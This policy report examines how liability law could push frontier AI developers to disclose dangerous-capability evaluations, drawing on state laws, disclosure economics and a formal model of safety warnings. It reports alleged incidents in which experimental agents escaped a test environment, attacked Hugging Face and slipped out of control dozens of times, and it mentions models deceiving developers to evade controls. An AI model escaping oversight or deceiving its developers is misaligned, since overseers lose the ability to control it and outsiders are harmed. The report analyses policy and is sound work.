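# Liability rules that push AI developers to disclose evidence of dangerous capabilities

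## What frontier developers know and what they must already disclose

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for the ability to cause serious harm, and they mostly decide who sees the results. Liability law, which determines who pays when one party harms another, can influence that decision. A legislature or court can penalize a company for withholding results by raising the damages it owes, requiring it to prove that it is not liable, or letting a jury assume that the withheld evidence was unfavorable. It can also protect a company that discloses its results from some lawsuits. How much these rules could achieve depends on what developers know and how much of it statutes already require them to disclose.

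### The evidence a developer holds

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. To test for cyberattacks, evaluators build an isolated computer network (a sandbox), plant weaknesses in it, and give the model a goal such as taking control of a particular server. They record how many steps of the attack the model completes and how much human help it needs. In biology, evaluators can't test the actual harm, so they measure stand-ins. They might ask the model to find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure and compare its answers with those of specialists. They might also give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, set both a harmless task that needs similar skills, and measure how much further the first group gets, a difference they call uplift.

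Scores depend heavily on how hard the evaluators try. A model that fails at first may succeed with better tools or after fifty attempts. Developers therefore often test a version with few safeguards to learn what it can do, and separately test whether the safeguards (trained refusals, filters that scan conversations) stop a determined user. An outsider who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model is harmless or the evaluators didn't try hard enough.

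The developer then compares the results with thresholds it wrote itself. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "critical" for cyber risk, according to Nolan and Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. "Critical" is the highest level, for models that can carry out advanced cyberattacks on their own.

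Besides evaluation results, a developer holds records of its safeguard tests, incident records (monitoring logs, letters from victims, internal analyses of what went wrong), and findings about models that only its own staff use, which can be much more capable than anything on sale. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 suggests how much these records can contain. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details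 of all the incidents it knows about. According to the State, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

These are one side's allegations in an undecided case, but the core event is not in much doubt, because OpenAI itself disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment. The figure of 80 is more relevant here, because it suggests that the public knows the details of only some of these episodes.

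### The disclosure duties in December 2026

The two disclosure regimes in force for this kind of evidence are California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois frontier law take effect on January 1, 2027.

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or starts to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

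Most of the relevant duties fall only on large developers. A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments under the framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. A smaller frontier developer must also publish a transparency report, but the report need only cover details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

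Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face a fine under it.

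The definitions exclude many harms. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control. A model that could help criminals shut one hospital for a week would probably not meet this definition.

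"Critical safety incident" is narrower still in one respect, since most of its categories require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control count only if someone dies or is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The one category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An escape like the one in July would be reportable only under that category if nobody was hurt and the losses stayed well under a billion dollars, and a company's lawyers could dispute each of its conditions.

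New York's law began as a more demanding bill, but amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 brought it into line with California's, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful. One is the deadline for reporting an incident, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets at 72 hours after the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This makes it harder to delay a report by keeping an internal investigation open. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further reporting rules without new legislation. California's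 Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53.

Illinois passed the first state law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit and framework duties do not start until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed bill, which predates the signed text, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions, and bars any financial interest between auditor and developer apart from the fee (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. An auditor with that access could catch a company that ran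 a test and left the result out of its summary. But the audit measures compliance with the statute and the company's own framework, so a company that promised only weak tests could pass.

All three states let developers redact what they publish in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must explain the redaction where it can and keep the unredacted version for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk are exempt from public records requests, so an injured person or a researcher cannot use such requests to get them from the state.

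Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* contrasts this threshold with the one in the American laws, which is ten times higher. Providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, and keep their models secure. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 55 does not require them to publish evaluation results. Companies that signed a more detailed voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each covered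 model's risks. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover is €300 million.

| Law | Who must comply | What they disclose, and to whom | Deadline for incidents | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Framework and transparency reports to the public; incidents and internal-use risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
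| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same thresholds | Same public documents; incidents and internal-use summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois law (from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Same thresholds | Same public documents plus a redacted audit report; incidents to the emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
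| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Serious incidents and corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

John Bailey compares the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This argument has some merit, since a statute that listed particular tests in 2025 would already be out of date. But each developer decides which tests its own framework promises, and it must disclose results only from those tests. A compute threshold can also become outdated. A model that reached dangerous capabilities on fewer than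 10^26 operations would fall outside all three state laws. SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

The state duties may not last either. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework*, and SB 53 by its own terms gives way to any federal law that preempts it.

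### The first year of SB 53

Before the law took effect, critics predicted that nobody would be able to tell whether companies obeyed it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that SB 53 only makes companies disclose their intentions. This is true of the framework, which states what a company plans to do, but slightly overstated for the law as a whole, since large developers must also summarize results.

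The best-documented compliance dispute so far began in September 2026, much as the advocacy group had expected, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Nolan and Forlini). In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework that committed it to assess each new model in four categories (cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign a risk tier in each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but its published reports on them contain no risk tiers.

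OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. For three of the four categories, the dispute might only be about format. The fourth, loss of control, is different because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, according to the Midas Project, and loss of control is what happened in July. No court has ruled on the accusation. If each release counted as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

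The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had made a specific public promise in its May framework and then visibly not kept it. If the framework had been vaguer, the group would have had nothing to compare the releases with. SB 53 does not obviously reward a company for writing a precise framework, and other companies may learn from this episode to write vague ones.

A broader review arrived in November. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examine how California should put the law into practice. The title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which supplied the law's basic idea: let companies design their own risk management, make them disclose the evidence for it, and let government check. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support that approach and call SB 53 a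 critical first step. They also conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and needs to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. In other words the "verify" half is still weak. (Several contributors have since joined AI companies or the California agency that receives the reports, which is worth knowing but does not make the criticism less credible.)

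No official figures on incident reports are available yet. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary until 2027, and that summary will be anonymized and aggregated. So nobody outside the state government can yet say how many incidents companies reported in the law's first year, let alone how many they should have reported.

Government lawyers have also sought the same evidence under older laws. California's suit against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes in its caption, not SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony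 from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Government lawyers would have little reason to send subpoenas if the disclosure statutes already gave them what they wanted.

### What an injured person would have to prove

None of the state laws lets an injured person sue a developer for breaking a disclosure duty. In California and Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws specify that they create no private right to sue. But all three laws leave other legal remedies intact. If an attacker uses a model to encrypt a hospital's records, for example, the hospital can still sue the developer under tort law, the ordinary law of civil wrongs.

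A lawsuit against a developer would most likely claim negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. American courts often explain "reasonable" with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose cost B was less than P × L, the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. If an extra filter costs $2 million and would have removed a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, then P × L is $10 million and leaving the filter out looks negligent. Evaluation results are evidence of P and of whether the developer knew it.

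Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some defective products. American courts have not settled whether an AI model belongs in either group. The hospital would still have to show that the model caused its loss, which may be hard if the attacker also used other tools.

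The burden of proof has two parts. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence on an issue for the court or jury to consider it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince them, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In a civil case the claimant normally bears both, and must show that its version is more likely true than not. Legislatures can change this, and SB 53 does so for employees who claim retaliation for reporting a danger. The employee must first show that the report contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. SB 53 does not shift the burden in this way for people whom a model has harmed.

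The hospital will have great difficulty proving its case because the evidence is in the developer's files. In American courts, pretrial discovery lets each side make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery can reach the full test results behind a published summary, including the unredacted documents that SB 53 makes companies keep for five years. But it usually begins in earnest only after the claimant has filed a complaint plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss, which may be hard to write without having seen the test results. A confidentiality order or a settlement may also keep the evidence from becoming public. European courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure between parties, though the EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help.

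If the hospital wins, it receives compensatory damages, which cover its loss. A court may add punitive damages to punish and deter especially bad conduct. In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so claimants look for documents such as an internal memo showing that executives knew of a danger and hid it. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional. Even so, a single verdict could be many times larger than any fine under the state laws.

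Tort law can therefore reach harms far smaller than a billion dollars, and no statute caps the damages at $1 million. But a lawsuit begins after somebody is hurt, and evidence of dangerous capabilities is most useful before then. A liability rule adds to the existing duties only if the prospect of a suit changes what a developer tests, records and reveals today. The remaining questions are how much it can add, and whether it can do so without giving the developer a reason to look less closely for dangerous capabilities.

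## Why developers withhold evidence of danger

A liability rule that penalizes silence is worth having only if developers would otherwise keep quiet. Frontier AI mostly doesn't meet the conditions for what economists call unraveling. In theory, unraveling leads companies to disclose voluntarily, because customers would assume the worst about any company that said nothing.

### Why silence should fail

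Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out the argument. Grossman imagines a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie, but can say nothing or give only a minimum, such as "at least three". A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said so. Likewise, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

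Suppose an AI developer has tested its model for dangerous capabilities. The model's safety value is what customers would pay for it if they saw the results. The value ranges from 0 for the most alarming results to 100 for the most reassuring, with every value equally likely. The developer can publish the results for free or stay silent, but it can't fake them.

Suppose customers at first infer nothing from silence. They would pay a silent developer the average, 50, so every developer above 50 does better by publishing. Once customers realize this, they know a silent developer is between 0 and 50, and they pay only 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now publish too, and the price of a silent developer's model falls to 12.5, then 6.25. After seven rounds it is below 1. Only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

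The rounds only illustrate the logic, and Milgrom's proof doesn't use them. A developer can always publish everything and receive the true value of its model, so it will choose something else only if that brings in at least as much. But customers who interpret reports correctly pay, on average, exactly what the models are worth. If every developer receives at least the true value of its model and the average payment equals the average value, no developer can receive more than its model's true value, so none gains by hiding results.

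Grossman concluded that when disclosure is free, a law that requires it adds nothing useful to a law against lying. He thought it could even do harm. If buyers can sue over any omitted fact and search the seller's records for evidence, the seller will protect itself by disclosing so much that buyers will struggle to find what matters. Any liability rule that penalizes nondisclosure runs this risk. But Grossman warned that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and he told readers to view the policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

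Milgrom's version also requires that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. In one case he considers, the buyer can absorb only a few facts out of a known number. The seller then reports the most favorable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A developer that publishes a summary of its evaluations is in a similar position, but its readers often don't know how many evaluations it ran, so they can't make the same correction.

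### Costs and missing evidence

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a modest cost of disclosure stops the unraveling, in which customers' suspicion of silence pushes every developer to publish. Suppose developers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with the most dangerous at the bottom, and publishing costs 10. If every developer below some value t stays silent, customers pay a silent developer t/2, the average of that group. A developer at t does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t − 10 = t/2, and t = 20. A developer at 15 would keep only 5 after publishing but receives 10 if it stays silent. The most dangerous fifth of developers therefore stay silent, even if customers reason perfectly.

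Competitors, shareholders or employees may use disclosed information in ways that hurt the company, as Zhu explains in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides on Verrecchia's model. An AI developer also has to do work to prepare the evidence, such as removing details that would help an attacker.

Liability law may also make alarming test results the most expensive to publish, because they can help prove negligence. In Verrecchia's model, every result costs the same to publish. If publishing a result in the bottom half of the range instead cost 20, every developer with a result below 40 would stay silent.

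Ronald Dye in 1985, followed by Jung and Kwon in 1988, found that silence can survive even when publication is free. Their models drop the assumption that the company certainly has evidence. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that a developer holds test results, and a developer without any can't prove that it has none. Its model is worth 50 on average. The silent group then contains all the developers without evidence, plus those with evidence below some threshold t. Customers pay the average value of this mixed group, and a developer at the threshold must be indifferent between that price and its own value:

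(0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100) = t

The threshold, t, is about 41. In general, t = 100 × √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the developer holds evidence. If p is 90%, the threshold is about 24.

| Cost of publishing | Chance that the developer holds evidence | Which developers with evidence stay silent | What customers pay a silent developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
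| None | 100% | Only those at 0 | 0 |
| None | 99% | Below 9 | 9 |
| None | 90% | Below 24 | 24 |
| None | 50% | Below 41 | 41 |
| 10 | 100% | Below 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 50% | Below 52 | 42 |

Even if customers are 90% sure that a developer has test results, the developer can hide almost the worst quarter of them. Outsiders usually can't remove the remaining doubt by running the tests themselves. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argue in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that there is no substitute for a developer's own evaluations, since its researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it.

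This suggests a fairly undemanding remedy, which is to make developers list the tests they have run, even without the results. Such a rule would move the chance toward 100%, so customers' suspicion would put more pressure on developers to disclose the results. It would also give a developer a reason not to run a test at all, a choice that these models leave out.

### Readers who are not suspicious enough

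All of these thresholds assume that customers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and chose whether to show it to a second player, the receiver. The sender couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If the theory is right, senders reveal every number from 2 up, and receivers who see nothing guess 1.

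Senders revealed favorable numbers but withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average, so the senders were not simply making a mistake. A sender with a 2 gains from silence whenever the receiver will guess more than 2. Many receivers guessed too high after silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. If senders hide every 1 and 2 and nothing else, the best guess after silence is 1.5, while a receiver who guesses 3 is ignoring the silence altogether.

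The game was easier than the real task in some ways. Receivers knew that the sender always had a number and that showing it was free. People judging an AI developer know neither, and they can't learn much from feedback because catastrophic accidents are rare. But a bank buying an AI system has lawyers and security staff, and may be more suspicious than a laboratory volunteer. The experiment is good evidence that people don't automatically treat silence as bad news, but it doesn't measure how large the error is in this market.

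### When the victims are not customers

A developer loses money by staying silent only if its paying customers react to the silence. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital that never bought it, the hospital may have been as suspicious of the developer's silence as Grossman's buyers, but it had no purchase to refuse or price to negotiate.

A small change to the earlier example shows how much this matters. Let the scale from 0 to 100 now measure safety for everyone, and suppose that one extra point of safety raises what customers will pay by only a fraction, a, because outsiders would suffer the rest of the harm. Publication again costs 10. A developer at the threshold gains a × t/2 by publishing, so t = 20/a. If customers bear all the harm, the threshold is 20, as before. If they bear half, it is 40. If they bear a fifth or less, no developer publishes anything. (With no publication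 cost, even a small a would be enough to make everyone publish, so the trouble comes from the combination.)

Customers may even want the dangerous capability. A security company wants a model that is good at finding software flaws, and it might take a developer's silence about cyberattack tests as a sign that the model is weak. The developer could then have good commercial reasons to publish alarming scores while keeping quiet about a safeguard that failed.

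Grossman's second remedy, for cases where a seller can't easily prove quality, is a warranty that pays the buyer if the product fails. Buyers will suspect any seller that offers less than full cover. This doesn't help the hospital either, since it has no contract with the developer and nobody is competing to offer it one.

Tort law can make the developer pay for the hospital's losses anyway. That gives the developer a reason to prevent the harm, but not necessarily to disclose its results. If it would owe the same damages whether or not it had published them, publishing reduces its expected liability only to the extent that it helps someone prevent the harm. To create a stronger incentive to disclose, the law has to make the amount owed, or the chance of having to pay it, depend on disclosure.

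### Warnings that also inform a rival

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing, a program to help defenders patch the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Whatever Anthropic's motives were, anyone who believed the warning also learned that Anthropic had a model that could find those flaws.

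*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to motivate a formal model. Laboratory A has run a safety evaluation. It privately knows whether it has verifiable evidence of a danger, whether its research has reached a valuable milestone, and how much a warning would cost to prepare. If it has evidence, it can warn the public or stay silent. A warning proves the danger but contains nothing about the milestone. Defenders respond to the warning, for instance by patching software, which lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt both laboratories. Laboratory B, the rival, sees whether A has issued a warning and then either keeps to its research schedule or accelerates, perhaps by bringing forward a training run.

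In Ding's numerical example, acceleration is worth 10 to B if A has reached the milestone, because B can still catch up and compete for the market, and nothing if A hasn't. Accelerating costs B 3, and a confirmed danger adds 3 in expected accident losses. If B puts the probability that A has reached the milestone at m, B expects to gain 10m − 6 by accelerating after a warning. This is positive when m is above 60%, the pursuit threshold. In Ding's notation, the threshold is u = (c + h − v<sub>L</sub>) ÷ (v<sub>H</sub> − v<sub>L</sub>), where c is the ordinary cost of acceleration, h is the extra cost from the confirmed danger, and v<sub>H</sub> and v<sub>L</sub> are the values of acceleration when A has and hasn't reached the milestone.

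Advanced projects produce evidence of danger more often. In the example, 70% of laboratories with such evidence have reached the milestone, compared with 10% of those without it. If warnings came from a random sample of laboratories with evidence, B would accelerate after every warning, because 70% is above the threshold. With no news, B would keep to its schedule.

But A chooses whether to issue a warning, so warnings don't come from a random sample. A's benefit from a warning, b, is its own protection from the accident plus any outside reward for reporting. The cost of preparing the warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. When B accelerates, A loses 3 if it has reached the milestone, because it has a lead to protect, and 1 if it hasn't.

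Suppose that b = 4. If B accelerated after every warning, an advanced laboratory would warn only when preparation cost less than 1, while other laboratories would warn when it cost up to 3. Advanced laboratories would then issue only about 44% of warnings, too few to make accelerating worthwhile for B. If B never accelerated, they would issue 70%, enough to make it worthwhile. In the only stable outcome, B accelerates after about 61% of warnings, and advanced laboratories issue exactly 60% of all warnings, which leaves B indifferent between accelerating and not.

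Advanced laboratories therefore withhold more, although the public probably most needs their warnings. In this outcome, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence issue a warning, compared with 28% of other laboratories with evidence. If preparation costs 3, a laboratory that is behind warns the public, while one that is ahead withholds the same evidence.

One obvious response is to pay laboratories to report. If B's behavior stayed the same, a subsidy would lead some silent laboratories to warn, including proportionally more of the advanced ones, and the advanced share of warnings would rise above 60%. B therefore accelerates more often, which deters some of these laboratories until the share returns to 60%. Both kinds of laboratory still end up warning more than before, and each warning is more likely to make B accelerate. Because these two effects multiply, the overall probability of acceleration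 rises with the square of b.

| Outside reward for a warning | Advanced laboratories with evidence that warn | Other laboratories with evidence that warn | Chance that B accelerates after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 (b = 4) | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

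The table compares accident risk with the 3.6% risk that the example's figures imply if nobody can issue warnings. Risk is lowest when the reward is 1.725, and with a large reward, warnings do more harm than good. A regulator that looked only at the published warnings would miss this, because the advanced share is 60% in the first three rows and barely different in the fourth.

In this model, voluntary warnings always lower accident risk if laboratories get no reward for them. A laboratory pays to prepare a warning and suffers if its rival speeds up, and its only benefit is a lower chance of an accident. It will therefore warn only if the protection outweighs the added danger from the race. With an outside reward, it may warn even when doing so raises accident risk. Ding counts legal safe harbors as rewards, along with publicity and direct subsidies. Warnings can also raise the risk if they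 protect the laboratory's own users while the race endangers outsiders whose losses it doesn't bear.

Ding doesn't analyze liability, but the formulas suggest that it would work differently from a subsidy, because it can also increase what the rival stands to lose by accelerating. In the example, B would lose 100 in an accident. If liability raised that loss to 125, the pursuit threshold would rise from 60% to 70%, and B would no longer accelerate after any warning. The size of this change depends on invented numbers, but its direction is more reliable, provided that B expects a court to hold it responsible for an accident its haste made more likely.

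### Confidential warnings

A confidential channel to defenders also reduces the race in Ding's model. In this version, laboratories can either warn the public or report privately to a smaller group of defenders, for the same outside reward. A private report lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3. With b = 4 for a public warning, the chance that B accelerates after one falls from 61% to 8%. About 31% of advanced laboratories with evidence and 33% of the rest now report, either publicly or privately, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.159 percentage points.

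An advanced laboratory can now report privately instead of warning the public. If B accelerated after more than about 8% of public warnings, every advanced laboratory would report privately. Only laboratories that are behind would then issue public warnings, and B would have no reason to accelerate in response.

In the example, if laboratories had to report every dangerous finding publicly, B would accelerate after each report, and accident risk would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If the reports went through the narrower confidential channel instead, the risk would fall by 0.4 points. Both figures assume that laboratories keep running the same tests. This somewhat supports California's decision to keep incident reports out of public records, though a report helps only if the state office that receives it passes it on to people who can act. One drawback of confidentiality is that it keeps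 the reports from people who might sue.

Even in the model, confidential reporting is not always safer. If it were the only channel and reached few defenders, the lost protection could outweigh the benefit of avoiding a race.

### What Ding's model leaves untested

The model has one warning, one rival and a danger that is either present or absent. Ding shows that the main pattern still holds under many other distributions of preparation costs, and when rivals differ in how much acceleration costs them. When rivals differ, the advanced share of warnings rises slightly with the subsidy instead of staying fixed.

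Changing other assumptions could reverse the result. The model assumes that the rival can still catch up. If A's lead were insurmountable, news of its progress would discourage B, and advanced laboratories would have a reason to disclose. The model also takes the evidence of danger as given, so it leaves out the possibility that a laboratory avoids the problem by not testing.

The Mythos Preview announcement doesn't fit the model exactly either. In the model, a rival must infer A's progress from the warning alone. Anthropic published summaries of Mythos Preview's benchmark results alongside its warning, so OpenAI could read about much of the progress directly. OpenAI expanded its own program of restricted access to cyber tools a week later, but that program had been running since February, and wider access for defenders isn't the risky acceleration the model describes. Ding acknowledges that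 no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

Ding has one documented case of a laboratory reacting quickly to news of progress elsewhere. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of an outside breakthrough. This makes it plausible that a laboratory would react to a rival's progress. But the rumors were about mathematics and included no warning of danger, so the case can't show that safety warnings have the same effect.

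The model's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet estimated them from real laboratories. Ding suggests comparing voluntary warnings with complete evaluation logs that an oversight body or outside evaluator holds in confidence. This would show whether advanced laboratories withhold more. Researchers would also need to know what a rival had planned before the warning, or they might mistake an already scheduled training run for a reaction to it.

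## How liability can discourage testing

If a developer faces heavy liability for hiding bad results, it may decide not to run the tests, since it can't disclose results it doesn't have. This is the main objection to forcing disclosure. The models of Grossman, Verrecchia and Ding all take the evidence as given, so they can't show this effect. Legal scholars described it in detail for toxic chemicals, where missing tests are fairly easy to count.

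### Immunity for ignorance

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) writes that more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research behind them, and holds American courts partly responsible. A person with cancer who sues a manufacturer must prove that its chemical caused the illness. Courts require some scientific research showing that the chemical can cause that kind of harm, and some insist on studies of disease in exposed people. If nobody has done the research, the claim usually fails before trial. Claimants can rarely afford to do it, government programs test few chemicals, and trade secrecy can prevent outsiders from learning what a product contains. A manufacturer that runs no tests is therefore fairly safe from lawsuits, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

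Testing can be riskier for a manufacturer than not testing. Some states give a complete defense to a manufacturer whose research was state of the art when it sold the product. But the claimant usually chooses where to sue, and can pick a state without that defense. Even in a state that has it, a jury may decide that the research fell slightly short of the state of the art. The manufacturer then loses the defense, and the claimant can use the manufacturer's own studies against it.

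Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation* (1997) proposed that people suing a chemical's manufacturer should no longer have to prove that the chemical caused their injury. Pierce's *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, which criticizes both this proposal and a related one by Wagner, describes how Berger's would work. The claimant would show exposure to the chemical, an injury of a type it might cause, and a careless failure to test or warn. The manufacturer would then have to prove that its chemical wasn't the cause, which it could rarely do. Wagner's proposal also bases liability on inadequate testing, but gives immunity to a manufacturer that completes a comprehensive set of tests and finds its product safe. Wagner's later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), argues that liability rules must make companies disclose what they know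 and investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

The 80% figure doesn't measure how much of the ignorance came from liability law. Tests were expensive and regulators seldom demanded them, so many chemicals would probably have gone untested under any tort rule. Wagner found no empirical study of liability's effect on testing. Her argument applies mainly to harms that appear years after exposure and have many possible causes, because victims can more easily prove what caused an immediate injury.

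Frontier AI falls in between. A hospital knows at once that someone has encrypted its records, but it may be unable to show that a particular model helped. Developers also need to know what their models can do in order to improve and sell them, so they are unlikely to stop testing altogether. They are more likely to skip tests that have little commercial use and could produce very damaging results, such as an expensive trial of how much a model helps novices in biology.

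### A test that a disclosure duty stops

Suppose such a test costs a developer $2 million. It has an 80% chance of producing good news, which is worth $5 million in extra sales, and a 20% chance of producing bad news. Bad news costs the developer $30 million in lost sales and lawsuits if it discloses the result, and nothing if it hides the result.

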